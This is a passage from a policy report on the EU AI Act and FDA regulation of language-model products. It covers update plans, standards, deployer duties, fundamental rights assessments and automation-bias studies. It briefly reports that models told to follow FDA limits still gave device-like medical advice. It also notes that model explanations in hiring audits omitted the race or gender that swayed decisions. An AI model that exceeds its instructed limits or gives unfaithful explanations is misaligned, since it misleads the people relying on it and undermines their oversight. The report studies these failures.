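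| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | New assessment, unless the plan sets tests for the replacement and it passes them |

The last case matters most for the recruitment firm, because developers replace their models often. The firm could plan for a replacement by setting a fixed set of test applications, a minimum accuracy and the largest acceptable gap between groups. It would use the new model only if it passed these tests. A plan that states only that "the model may be updated" should not count, because it contains nothing to assess. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how much to cover in the first assessment. A broader plan costs more at the start but could save repeated assessments later.

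Small changes to the triage system can also add up. If the tool initially selects women at 92% of the rate for men and the plan allows a drop of three percentage points at each update, five updates could lower the figure to 77% without breaking the plan. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial one. The provider can prevent much of this drift by setting the plan's limits relative to the version originally assessed.

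CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to its series, and companies that often update their products would benefit from this approach. The argument is still reasonable, because a firm that must pay for a full assessment each time it fixes a fault may leave faults unfixed.

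CERRE describes a harder case, in which a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and passes the score to a second system that advises on anaesthesia and a third that raises alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems may then perform worse, because their vendors tested them with the old scores. No vendor has broken its plan, and it is unclear who should have tested the three systems together.

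A similar problem arises if the developer changes a hosted model without telling anyone, because the ranking tool may no longer be the system the recruitment firm assessed. According to CERRE, the Act contains little on how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about changes. The firm could require notice in its contract and also score the same 200 CVs every day. A sudden shift in the scores would be a reason to stop and investigate.

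### Are the standards ready?

Much of the Act uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which harmonised standards should make more precise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says these standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee. Following a standard is voluntary, and a system that follows one is presumed to comply only with the requirements that standard covers.

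The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, one harmonised standard for the Act existed and the others were still in development.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, but the presumption of compliance came later, when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its application to 14 October 2026.

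The standard changes less than that announcement suggests. It supports Article 17, so a company that follows it has good evidence that its procedures comply, but its product is not presumed to be accurate, secure or fair. No harmonised standard yet covers any of Articles 9 to 15, which makes two ways of avoiding a notified body unavailable. Biometric providers can choose to assess themselves only if they follow standards for those articles, and manufacturers of toys or lifts need such standards to use a standards-based procedure. The Commission could make both options available again by adopting its own official specifications.

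Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on subjects including risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The drafts are at different stages. The risk management draft went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

To save time, the standards bodies can now publish an AI standard without a final vote if the earlier consultation has a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When they skip the vote, they address the comments in the next version. If an expert points out that a method for measuring bias misses an important case, providers could be using the flawed method until that version comes out. That is probably better than having no standard when the duties begin, as long as the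 next version follows quickly.

The European Ombudsman has also investigated how the standards are written, questioning the Commission about transparency and inclusiveness. The Commission replied that it reviews each standard before citing it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked for more openness in November 2026. Her request matters to job applicants because a standard could determine which bias tests a hiring tool has to pass, and applicants will need to know who wrote it and why.

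### Notified bodies and the AI Office

Notified bodies for AI are also behind schedule. In the amendment, the European Union listed delays in setting up national assessment arrangements among its reasons for postponing the rules. The amendment lets a body that already works under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, apply once for both designations if that law provides for it. The Commission lists designated bodies in its public NANDO database.

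Each notified body's designation specifies what it may assess. The amendment contains codes for product types, three kinds of biometric system and the underlying technology, including one for systems based on general-purpose models. A manufacturer that puts a language model into a medical device therefore needs a body with expertise in both medical devices and general-purpose models. There is no code for hiring or credit, so the recruitment firm could pay a private auditor but couldn't get a notified body's certificate under the Act.

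Bodies that already assess products can assess AI before they obtain the new designation if authorities have already checked that they meet certain requirements of the Act. According to a recital, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would then end about six months before the product rules apply, and would help only manufacturers that want an early assessment. The article itself gives no end date and only requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The Commission should clarify when the power ends, because manufacturers need to know who can assess their products during those six months.

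The amendment also gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If OpenAI sold a hiring product built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise the recruitment firm's product even if it used the same model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts, along with certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

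The AI Office has a smaller role before a sale. It is responsible for assessing the systems it supervises only if they need a third-party assessment, so OpenAI would still assess its own hiring product. The Commission must delegate any third-party assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays the fee.

### Dates and systems already on sale

The rules for listed uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. CERRE explains that the Commission had proposed to link the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin even if the remaining standards are late again.

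Systems already on the market get a large exemption. A vendor that lawfully sells its first copy of a ranking tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

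This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. The incentive is probably weaker for products built on hosted language models, because model developers eventually retire old versions, and switching to a new one may well count as a significant change. An employer that buys a tool in 2028 should still ask whether the vendor has assessed it under the Act or is relying on the exemption. Otherwise the employer may assume that somebody has checked the tool for bias, even though the law did not yet require this when the tool was launched.

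### What does compliance cost?

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A supporting study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

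*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a higher, more recent estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, which it attributes to the Commission. This figure is second-hand and may include different items, so it does not show that costs have nearly tripled since 2021.

On all these estimates, the cost per customer is lower for products with many customers. A vendor that spends €40,000 on a tool for 200 employers spends €200 per employer, while a retailer that turns a chatbot into its own ranking tool bears the whole cost. Spreading the cost matters even more for the quality management system, since a specialist can use one system for all its products. These averages are a poor guide to the cost of the evidence itself. Testing a CV tool on past vacancies is fairly cheap, but the ambulance service's trial would involve around 150,000 calls.

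### Should providers assess themselves?

The recruitment firm earns nothing from its tool until it declares that the tool complies, so it has an interest in a favourable assessment. Mistakes are also unlikely to be discovered later, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the tool ranked them. It is odd that a tool that ranks thousands of job applicants needs no outside examination, when an outside body may examine the software that closes a lift's doors.

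Legislators defended this arrangement mainly on practical grounds. In the Act's recitals, they explain that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, and that the other listed uses carry different risks. They therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The delays since then support the concern about certifiers' capacity. If every hiring and credit tool had needed a certificate by December 2027, vendors, including those with good products, might have waited a long time for a body able to issue one.

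The lack of agreed testing methods is a weaker argument for self-assessment. Some bias appears only under realistic prompts, so an outside assessor who used simple prompts could certify a biased tool in good faith. But a provider faces the same uncertainty and can choose the prompts it knows will produce the better result. If anything, the lack of agreed methods is a reason to make providers disclose how they tested.

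Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest if the provider chooses and pays them, because a strict assessor may lose customers. The arrangement for systems under the AI Office reduces this problem, since the notified body acts for the Commission, which can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. This arrangement would be a sensible model if the EU extended outside assessment to hiring.

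The Commission can make that extension without new legislation. Under Article 43, it has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Nobody can answer the first question yet, because the duties have not begun. From December 2027, national authorities could pick registered hiring tools at random, ask for their files and repeat the bias tests with CVs the vendors have never seen. If many tools failed, the case for outside assessment would be strong, and assessors could use the authorities' method.

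Until then, most of the scrutiny will have to come from customers and public bodies. An equality body that needs a provider's documentation for its work can obtain it through the market surveillance authority. A large employer can make an independent test a condition of purchase, and it has more bargaining power before it signs the contract than after.

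## What must the deploying organisation check, and does human oversight work?

A vendor can test its product honestly and still know little about how it will perform for a particular customer. Suppose a vendor sells banks a tool that uses a language model to work out loan applicants' income from their payslips, bank statements and letters, and then recommends whether to lend. It misreads the income of 1% of employees and 8% of self-employed people, whose documents vary more. If 5% of the applicants in the vendor's tests were self-employed, the error rate was 1.35%. At a bank where 40% of applicants are self-employed, it would be 3.8%, nearly three times as high.

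Only the bank knows its mix of applicants. It also knows how long its loan officers spend on each file, which records they can consult, and whether enough of them would be left to do the work by hand if the tool failed. Likewise, an ambulance service whose software passes doubtful calls to a nurse has to know how many nurses are on duty overnight.

### What Article 26 requires of deployers

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the data that goes into the system, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and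 an organisation that uses a listed system to help make decisions about people must tell those people. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. A bank that has moved its loan officers to other jobs would find it hard to stop using the system, so it needs a fallback for legal as well as practical reasons. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

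Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. The paragraph that sets out this duty also requires deployers to suspend a dangerous system and report incidents, but the exception for financial institutions refers only to monitoring, so a bank should assume that the other two duties still apply.

Article 26 does not require a deployer to test the system on its own cases before relying on it. An employer could comply by reading the instructions, training two recruiters and switching the tool on. Some deployers have a further duty that is difficult to carry out properly without such a test.

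### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment?

A fundamental rights impact assessment is a written account of whom a system could harm and what the organisation will do about it, completed before the system is first used. As amended in July 2026, Article 27 requires one from public bodies and from private companies that provide public services, for any listed use except critical infrastructure (reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). It also requires one from any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

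The ambulance service must therefore carry out an assessment for its triage line, and the bank must do so for its lending tool. The retailer that ranks job applicants does not have to, although a town council that bought the same ranking tool would. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the requirement for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The complaint about scope is strong, because a large private employer can turn away far more applicants than a town council, and those applicants have just as much at stake.

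The deployer must send the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority but doesn't need anyone's approval to deploy. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the plan, and it does not require the deployer to consult the people affected or publish the assessment. The assessment's value will depend largely on whether someone at the authority reads it and asks questions. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), has called for oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support.

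On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from FRA, and its questions follow the structure of Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the template on one of their own systems, which should show whether the questions produce useful answers. It plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

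The 2026 amendment also made it easier to reuse other work. Many deployers already have to write a data protection impact assessment, and they may now refer to its relevant sections or copy them across. But the older document may not cover enough. Mantelero (2026) addresses this problem in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a May 2026 note for applicants for EU research money. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports Mantelero's finding that data protection assessments in practice give limited attention to other rights. A bank that copied its assessment across could describe its data security thoroughly and barely mention discrimination.

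### A worked example: a bank's lending tool

Suppose the bank receives 20,000 applications for personal loans a year, 8,000 of them from self-employed people. It buys the vendor's tool, which the vendor has assessed for credit decisions, so the bank is only a deployer. Its assessment might contain these answers:

| What Article 27 asks for | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| The process | The tool reads the documents and recommends approval, refusal or further checks; a loan officer decides |
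| Period and frequency | Every personal loan application for twelve months, then a review |
| People affected | All applicants, especially self-employed people, recent migrants with foreign documents, and people who live on disability benefits |
| Specific risks | Misread income, worse recommendations for some groups or neighbourhoods, and refusal letters that give the wrong reason |
| Human oversight | The officer works out the applicant's income before seeing the tool's figure and can overrule the tool without asking a manager |
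| Measures if harm occurs | A second officer decides again without the tool's output; the head of lending can switch the tool off |

The entry on specific risks is the most likely to be vague. At the error rates above, the tool would misread about 760 applicants' incomes a year, and 640 of those applicants would be self-employed. The authority would learn far more from those two numbers than from a statement that "errors may affect some groups". The bank can't get them from the vendor's overall figure of 1.35%.

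It then has to judge how serious each risk is. Mantelero's method, as Rijo describes it, rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed to it and how hard it is to reverse. The method gives no overall score, so good data protection can't make up for a high risk of discrimination. The note is advice for researchers, not official guidance on Article 27, but a bank can still use the method.

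Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and two universities, prefer to score risks numerically. Their paper, *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, combines an open-ended questionnaire with a matrix that scores the severity and probability of harm to each right. It applies this method to LoanLens, a credit-scoring system that pairs a conventional statistical model with a language-model assistant. Numerical scores make it easier to see whether a risk has grown since last year. But a score of 6 for discrimination is still an opinion unless it is based on a measurement, and readers may trust it more than they would trust the word "high". The bank would probably gain more from measuring error rates than from choosing between numbers and words.

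### Testing the system locally, in stages

The easiest measurement uses applications the bank has already decided. The bank could take 3,000 old files, remove any officers' notes that give away the decision, run the files through the tool, and compare its income figures with figures that two officers have agreed on. This would reveal the problem with self-employed applicants within days. The bank would learn less about the tool's recommendations, because it knows whether past borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have done so. If the tool and the past officers were unfair to the same people, their decisions would agree and the bank would not detect the unfairness.

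Next, the bank can run the tool in shadow mode on new applications, with its output hidden from officers. One month would give it about 1,700 comparisons on current documents, including the kind of blurred photographs and incomplete files that someone may have removed from the archive. Senior officers should examine every disagreement and a sample of the agreements, since the tool and the officer can both be wrong. The bank can also measure how long the tool takes and how often it fails to answer.

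Neither test shows what officers will do with a recommendation, so the bank needs a limited pilot, perhaps in two branches and only for small loans. It should write down beforehand what would end the pilot. Some events should end it at once, such as a recommendation that refers to an applicant's religion. Others, such as misread incomes, need a threshold. If the bank pauses whenever the tool misreads more than 50 incomes among 500 self-employed applicants, a tool with its usual 8% error rate would trigger a pause by chance about one time in twenty. A tool with double that error rate would almost certainly trigger one. The officers already work out each income themselves, so counting the errors adds little work.

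The bank has to keep monitoring the tool after launch. It can record how often officers overrule the tool, recheck a random sample of the recommendations they accepted, and track complaints by group. A fall in the rate of overruling could mean that the tool has improved or that officers have stopped checking its recommendations. Serious incidents under the Act include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so evidence of discrimination could oblige the bank to report an incident as well as adjust the tool.

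Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi followed much of this sequence, including a silent run for the clinicians in the comparison group. Most of the problems Penda found, such as alerts that came too late in a visit, would not have shown up in a test on old patient records.

### What Article 14 requires

The bank's plan, like most such plans, depends on an officer who notices when the tool is wrong. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule that is meant to make this possible. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building measures into the product or by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

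- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. A deployer may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the double check disproportionate.

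Under the AI Act, the provider only has to enable people to be aware of automation bias, so a warning in the manual might be enough even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the system's design and context of use as causes of the bias. The general requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could support a stricter reading, under which somebody has to show that reviewers catch errors. Recent evidence suggests that many reviewers fail to catch them.

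### How often do reviewers miss the machine's errors?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in gave an average score of 84.9% to the doctors with sound advice and 73.3% to those whose advice included errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

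The average covers all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the three cases with errors. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may be due to the second group not getting help rather than being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation with 223 health professionals that did have such a baseline. Compared with no advice, correct advice made participants much more likely to decide correctly, and incorrect advice made them less accurate.

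Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. A real product would probably be wrong less often, but reviewers who rarely see an error may be even less ready for one.

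In hiring, the reviewer's task is to notice a pattern across many recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The candidates were all men. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships of student and ethnic organisations, and had checked that the work histories were of similar quality. Every participant completed one round without recommendations, one with neutral recommendations, and two with recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured either White candidates or Black, Asian or Hispanic ones.

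Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were biased, people followed the bias in either direction. Under extreme bias, where the system recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. Their choices also stayed close to the recommendations under moderate bias, based on the preferences of real models. The recommendations sometimes swayed even participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

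This result is less surprising because the candidates were so similar. When two people seem equally good, a recommendation is a natural way to choose between them, and following it has no obvious downside for the employer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recruiters would pass over a clearly better candidate. But close calls are common in hiring, and in those cases a small bias in the tool decides who gets an interview. Wilson and her co-authors conclude in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that people can't adequately identify and correct such bias, and that rules that rely on a human in the loop fall short.

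### What helps reviewers?

Training is the usual remedy, but many doctors in the Pakistani trial went along with the errors even though all of them had taken a fairly long course. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. In the hiring experiment, people who first took a test of their own unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that employers could include such tests in training. But participants took the test just before screening, so employers should not expect the same effect from an annual course.

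Another common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 US doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The last two scores were not significantly different overall, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

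The trial could not show whether an independent first judgement protects against bad advice, because it included so little bad advice. The AI alone scored 87% and the researchers had planted no errors, so doctors generally gained by deferring to it. The bank still has reason to ask its officers for their own income figure first, because that is the only way to record what they thought before the tool influenced them.

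Everett and colleagues also found that doctors' diagnoses influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time if it had been given them, and 3% of the time if it hadn't. A second opinion is worth much less when the system has been given the first, so the ambulance service should give its software the nurse's notes but not the priority the nurse entered.

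*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a remedy. In the study, 72 trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

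The case ratings came from three language models made by different developers, so the doctors got extra information as well as a reminder to be careful. Qazi and colleagues tested both cues together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Other models may also recognise errors that researchers insert on purpose more easily than errors a model makes by itself, which they might share. The design is promising and inexpensive, but a bank would have to check that the ratings flag the tool's real mistakes.

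Explanations have worked less well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that written or visual explanations of an AI's output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong answers more. It also reports that people defer more to the AI when its answer is hard to verify. This suggests giving the loan officer a link from each figure to the bank statement line it came from, rather than a fluent paragraph about the applicant's finances.

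None of these trials varied how much time reviewers had, although time is probably what an employer will cut first. Wilson's participants had four minutes to review each round of five CVs. At that pace, reading 400 CVs would take more than five hours. At four minutes per CV, it would take almost 27. A retailer that bought a ranking tool to avoid this work is unlikely to pay staff to do it as oversight.

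### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Ben Green, a US scholar of government technology, argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight that human oversight policies expect of them. In his view, requiring it anyway lets an organisation rely on a protection that doesn't work to justify adopting a flawed system, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green would put the burden on the institution instead. It would have to justify and evaluate the system, which would then need democratic review and approval, according to a summary of his proposal in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

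The experiments support this argument's claim about people's abilities, at least for reviewers who see a recommendation and have limited time. They do not test how institutions behave, but the bank example shows how the harm could arise. Suppose the bank's directors will accept at most 200 uncorrected income errors a year. The tool makes 760, and the directors approve it because they assume that officers will catch three-quarters of them, leaving 190. If the officers catch only a quarter, 570 errors remain, and the directors have approved a tool they would have rejected without that assumption.

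The AI Act guards against one version of this, because a promise of human review does not exempt a system from the high-risk class. The Act is weaker on deployment, because Article 27 requires a description of the oversight but no evidence that it works. Green's remedy suits public bodies better than private ones, because a council can vote on a welfare tool but no elected body approves a bank's software. For a bank, the nearest substitute would be the financial supervisor.

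Human review is worth keeping despite this evidence. Officers who catch a quarter of the errors still spare 190 applicants a year from a wrong decision, and someone has to hear complaints from those affected by the errors they miss. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter objects only to treating oversight as "a panacea" and no longer worrying about the AI.

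### When review counts as a safeguard

The organisation should rely on human review only as far as it has measured how well reviewers catch errors, and until it has done so it should not count review as a safeguard. The bank can measure this by slipping fictitious applications with known errors into officers' ordinary work. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small study of breast imaging, points out that language models can now write realistic cases for this purpose at low cost, so institutions can test staff and AI together before real use.

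Suppose the officers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 84%. At 63%, around 280 of the 760 errors would get through, well above the directors' limit. The bank would need a larger test, a better tool or a better procedure before it could rely on its officers. It should repeat the test after a few months, when the novelty has worn off and the officers have seen a long run of correct answers.

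A reviewer also needs something to check the output against and the freedom to act on a doubt. The loan officer has the original documents, but would soon stop using them if the bank set a target of forty files a day or made the officer justify every disagreement in writing. The retailer's recruiters see only the twenty applicants whom the chatbot placed at the top. They can reject any of those twenty, but training would not help them find a good candidate among the other 380. Nobody reviews those 380 applications unless the retailer has someone read the CVs.

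## How do medical regulators review general-purpose models?

The AI Act doesn't require an outside body to examine a hiring or lending tool before it goes on sale. But in the US, the EU and the UK, makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices generally need a regulator or an authorised body to review the product first. A language model gets this review only if it is part of a medical device, which depends mainly on the purpose its maker states.

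### When does software count as a medical device?

In US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. EU and UK law also start from the manufacturer's intended purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts devices in Class I, II or III according to risk. Most Class II devices go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices normally need full approval, supported by clinical evidence.

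Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit, MedTech Dive reports. If a company sells an app that asks about chest pain and tells users whether to call an ambulance, it has to satisfy the FDA because the app has a medical purpose. A general chatbot is probably not a device, even if it gives the same answer to far more people, because its provider sells it for writing and coding and tells people not to rely on it for medical decisions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that general-purpose models carry such disclaimers while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. Independent researchers, not a regulator, found ChatGPT Health's weakness with severe asthma.

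US law also excludes some software that supports clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must advise a health professional rather than a patient, and must let that professional independently check the basis for its advice. The last condition is the hardest for language models to meet. They can always write out reasons, but in the hiring audits those reasons did not mention the race or gender that had changed the decision.

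The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 2 July 2026 that a product is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose and the product is objectively capable of achieving it. Bird & Bird's *Is Your Healthcare AI Tool a Medical Device?* describes the case, which concerned blank hospital wristbands that the manufacturer said improved patient safety. The Court found that the wristbands were not capable of achieving a medical purpose. The law firm adds that companies can't escape device law by calling a product administrative if it actually supports diagnosis or treatment. This is sensible advice, but it goes further than the wristband case, where the maker claimed too much. A general chatbot has a medical capability without a medical claim, and under the Court's test capability alone is not enough.

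### Can a model stay within a non-medical purpose?

A company could try to stay outside device law by instructing its model not to act as a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, using two popular language models without FDA authorisation. They told the models to follow the FDA's guidance on decision support and gave them a range of clinical scenarios. The models still readily produced device-like advice.

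That result is from September 2024, so it doesn't show how often current models would do the same. The 2026 triage tests on ChatGPT Health, GPT-5.2 and newer Gemini and Claude models did not repeat the experiment, because the researchers asked for urgent, patient-specific advice rather than testing whether a model could keep to a limit. A hospital that buys an assistant described as "not a medical device" could cheaply run Weissman and colleagues' test on the finished product, with the vendor's own instructions in place.

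### What did the FDA change in January 2026?

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support and on wellness products. It will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Under the earlier guidance, a tool that offered a doctor three antibiotics could avoid device regulation more easily than one that named the best of them. The FDA also said it would not focus its oversight on wellness products that take measurements such as blood glucose.

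Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the changes as promoting innovation in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that neither document specifically mentions AI and that the FDA did not seek public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the documents add some flexibility but are not a wholesale revision. That seems right for language models, because the change on single recommendations covers advice to professionals and does not apply to an app that tells patients how to treat themselves.

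### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Yet Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its maker bills it as the first with "patient-facing large language models". Both accounts can be true if the FDA counts only devices in which the generative part performs the medical function. In UpDoc, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose.

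*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports another near case, in which the software was derived from a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt for particular products). The software finds and locates abnormalities on X-rays, so it probably doesn't count as generative either.

| Product | What the AI does | Position with the FDA |
|---|---|---|
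| UpDoc | Talks to patients with type 2 diabetes; fixed software sets the dose | Cleared |
| Chest XRay | Marks nodules and other abnormalities | Cleared |
| Tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary | Interpret chest X-rays and draft the report | Breakthrough designation, which speeds up contact with the FDA but is not authorisation |
| Limbic | Delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone | In a pilot without premarket authorisation |
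| Dexcom's glucose sensor feature | Gives wellness recommendations | Not submitted; Dexcom said it did not need to be |

### What evidence did UpDoc submit?

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc shows what a submission can contain. A doctor enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice, by text or through a connected meter, and the software works out the next instruction.

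UpDoc compared its app with the d-Nav System, an older product with the same intended use. UpDoc submitted usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. It also submitted software records that traced the intended use to the app's functions and included test results, an analysis of what could go wrong and how the design prevents it, and a cybersecurity review. The entry for clinical studies reads "Not applicable".

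Omitting a clinical trial for the arithmetic was reasonable because the doctor sets the rule and engineers can test the calculation exhaustively. That reasoning doesn't apply to the conversation. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the algorithm will correctly calculate the dose for 150, and the patient may inject too much insulin. The usability studies may have covered such mistakes, but the summary contains no error rate for the conversation and no mention of a language model.

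The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company can make later without a new submission and the tests each change must pass. UpDoc's plan has six categories. They allow the company to raise the maximum configurable dose, add new insulins, support carbohydrate counting, translate the app into languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and accept data in new ways. Every change must preserve the fixed dosing logic and pass all the automated tests, and imported readings must exactly match manually entered ones.

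Replacing the language model is not among the six categories, so UpDoc would have to judge such a change under the ordinary rules on when a modified device needs a new submission. This could be a regular problem if the model's developer retires its models every year or two. The targets in UpDoc's plan are also better suited to calculations than to free text, which can't be required to match a reference word for word. A plan for a generative device would need statistical limits, such as a maximum number of unsafe answers in a fixed set of conversations the model has never seen.

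### Where is FDA policy heading?

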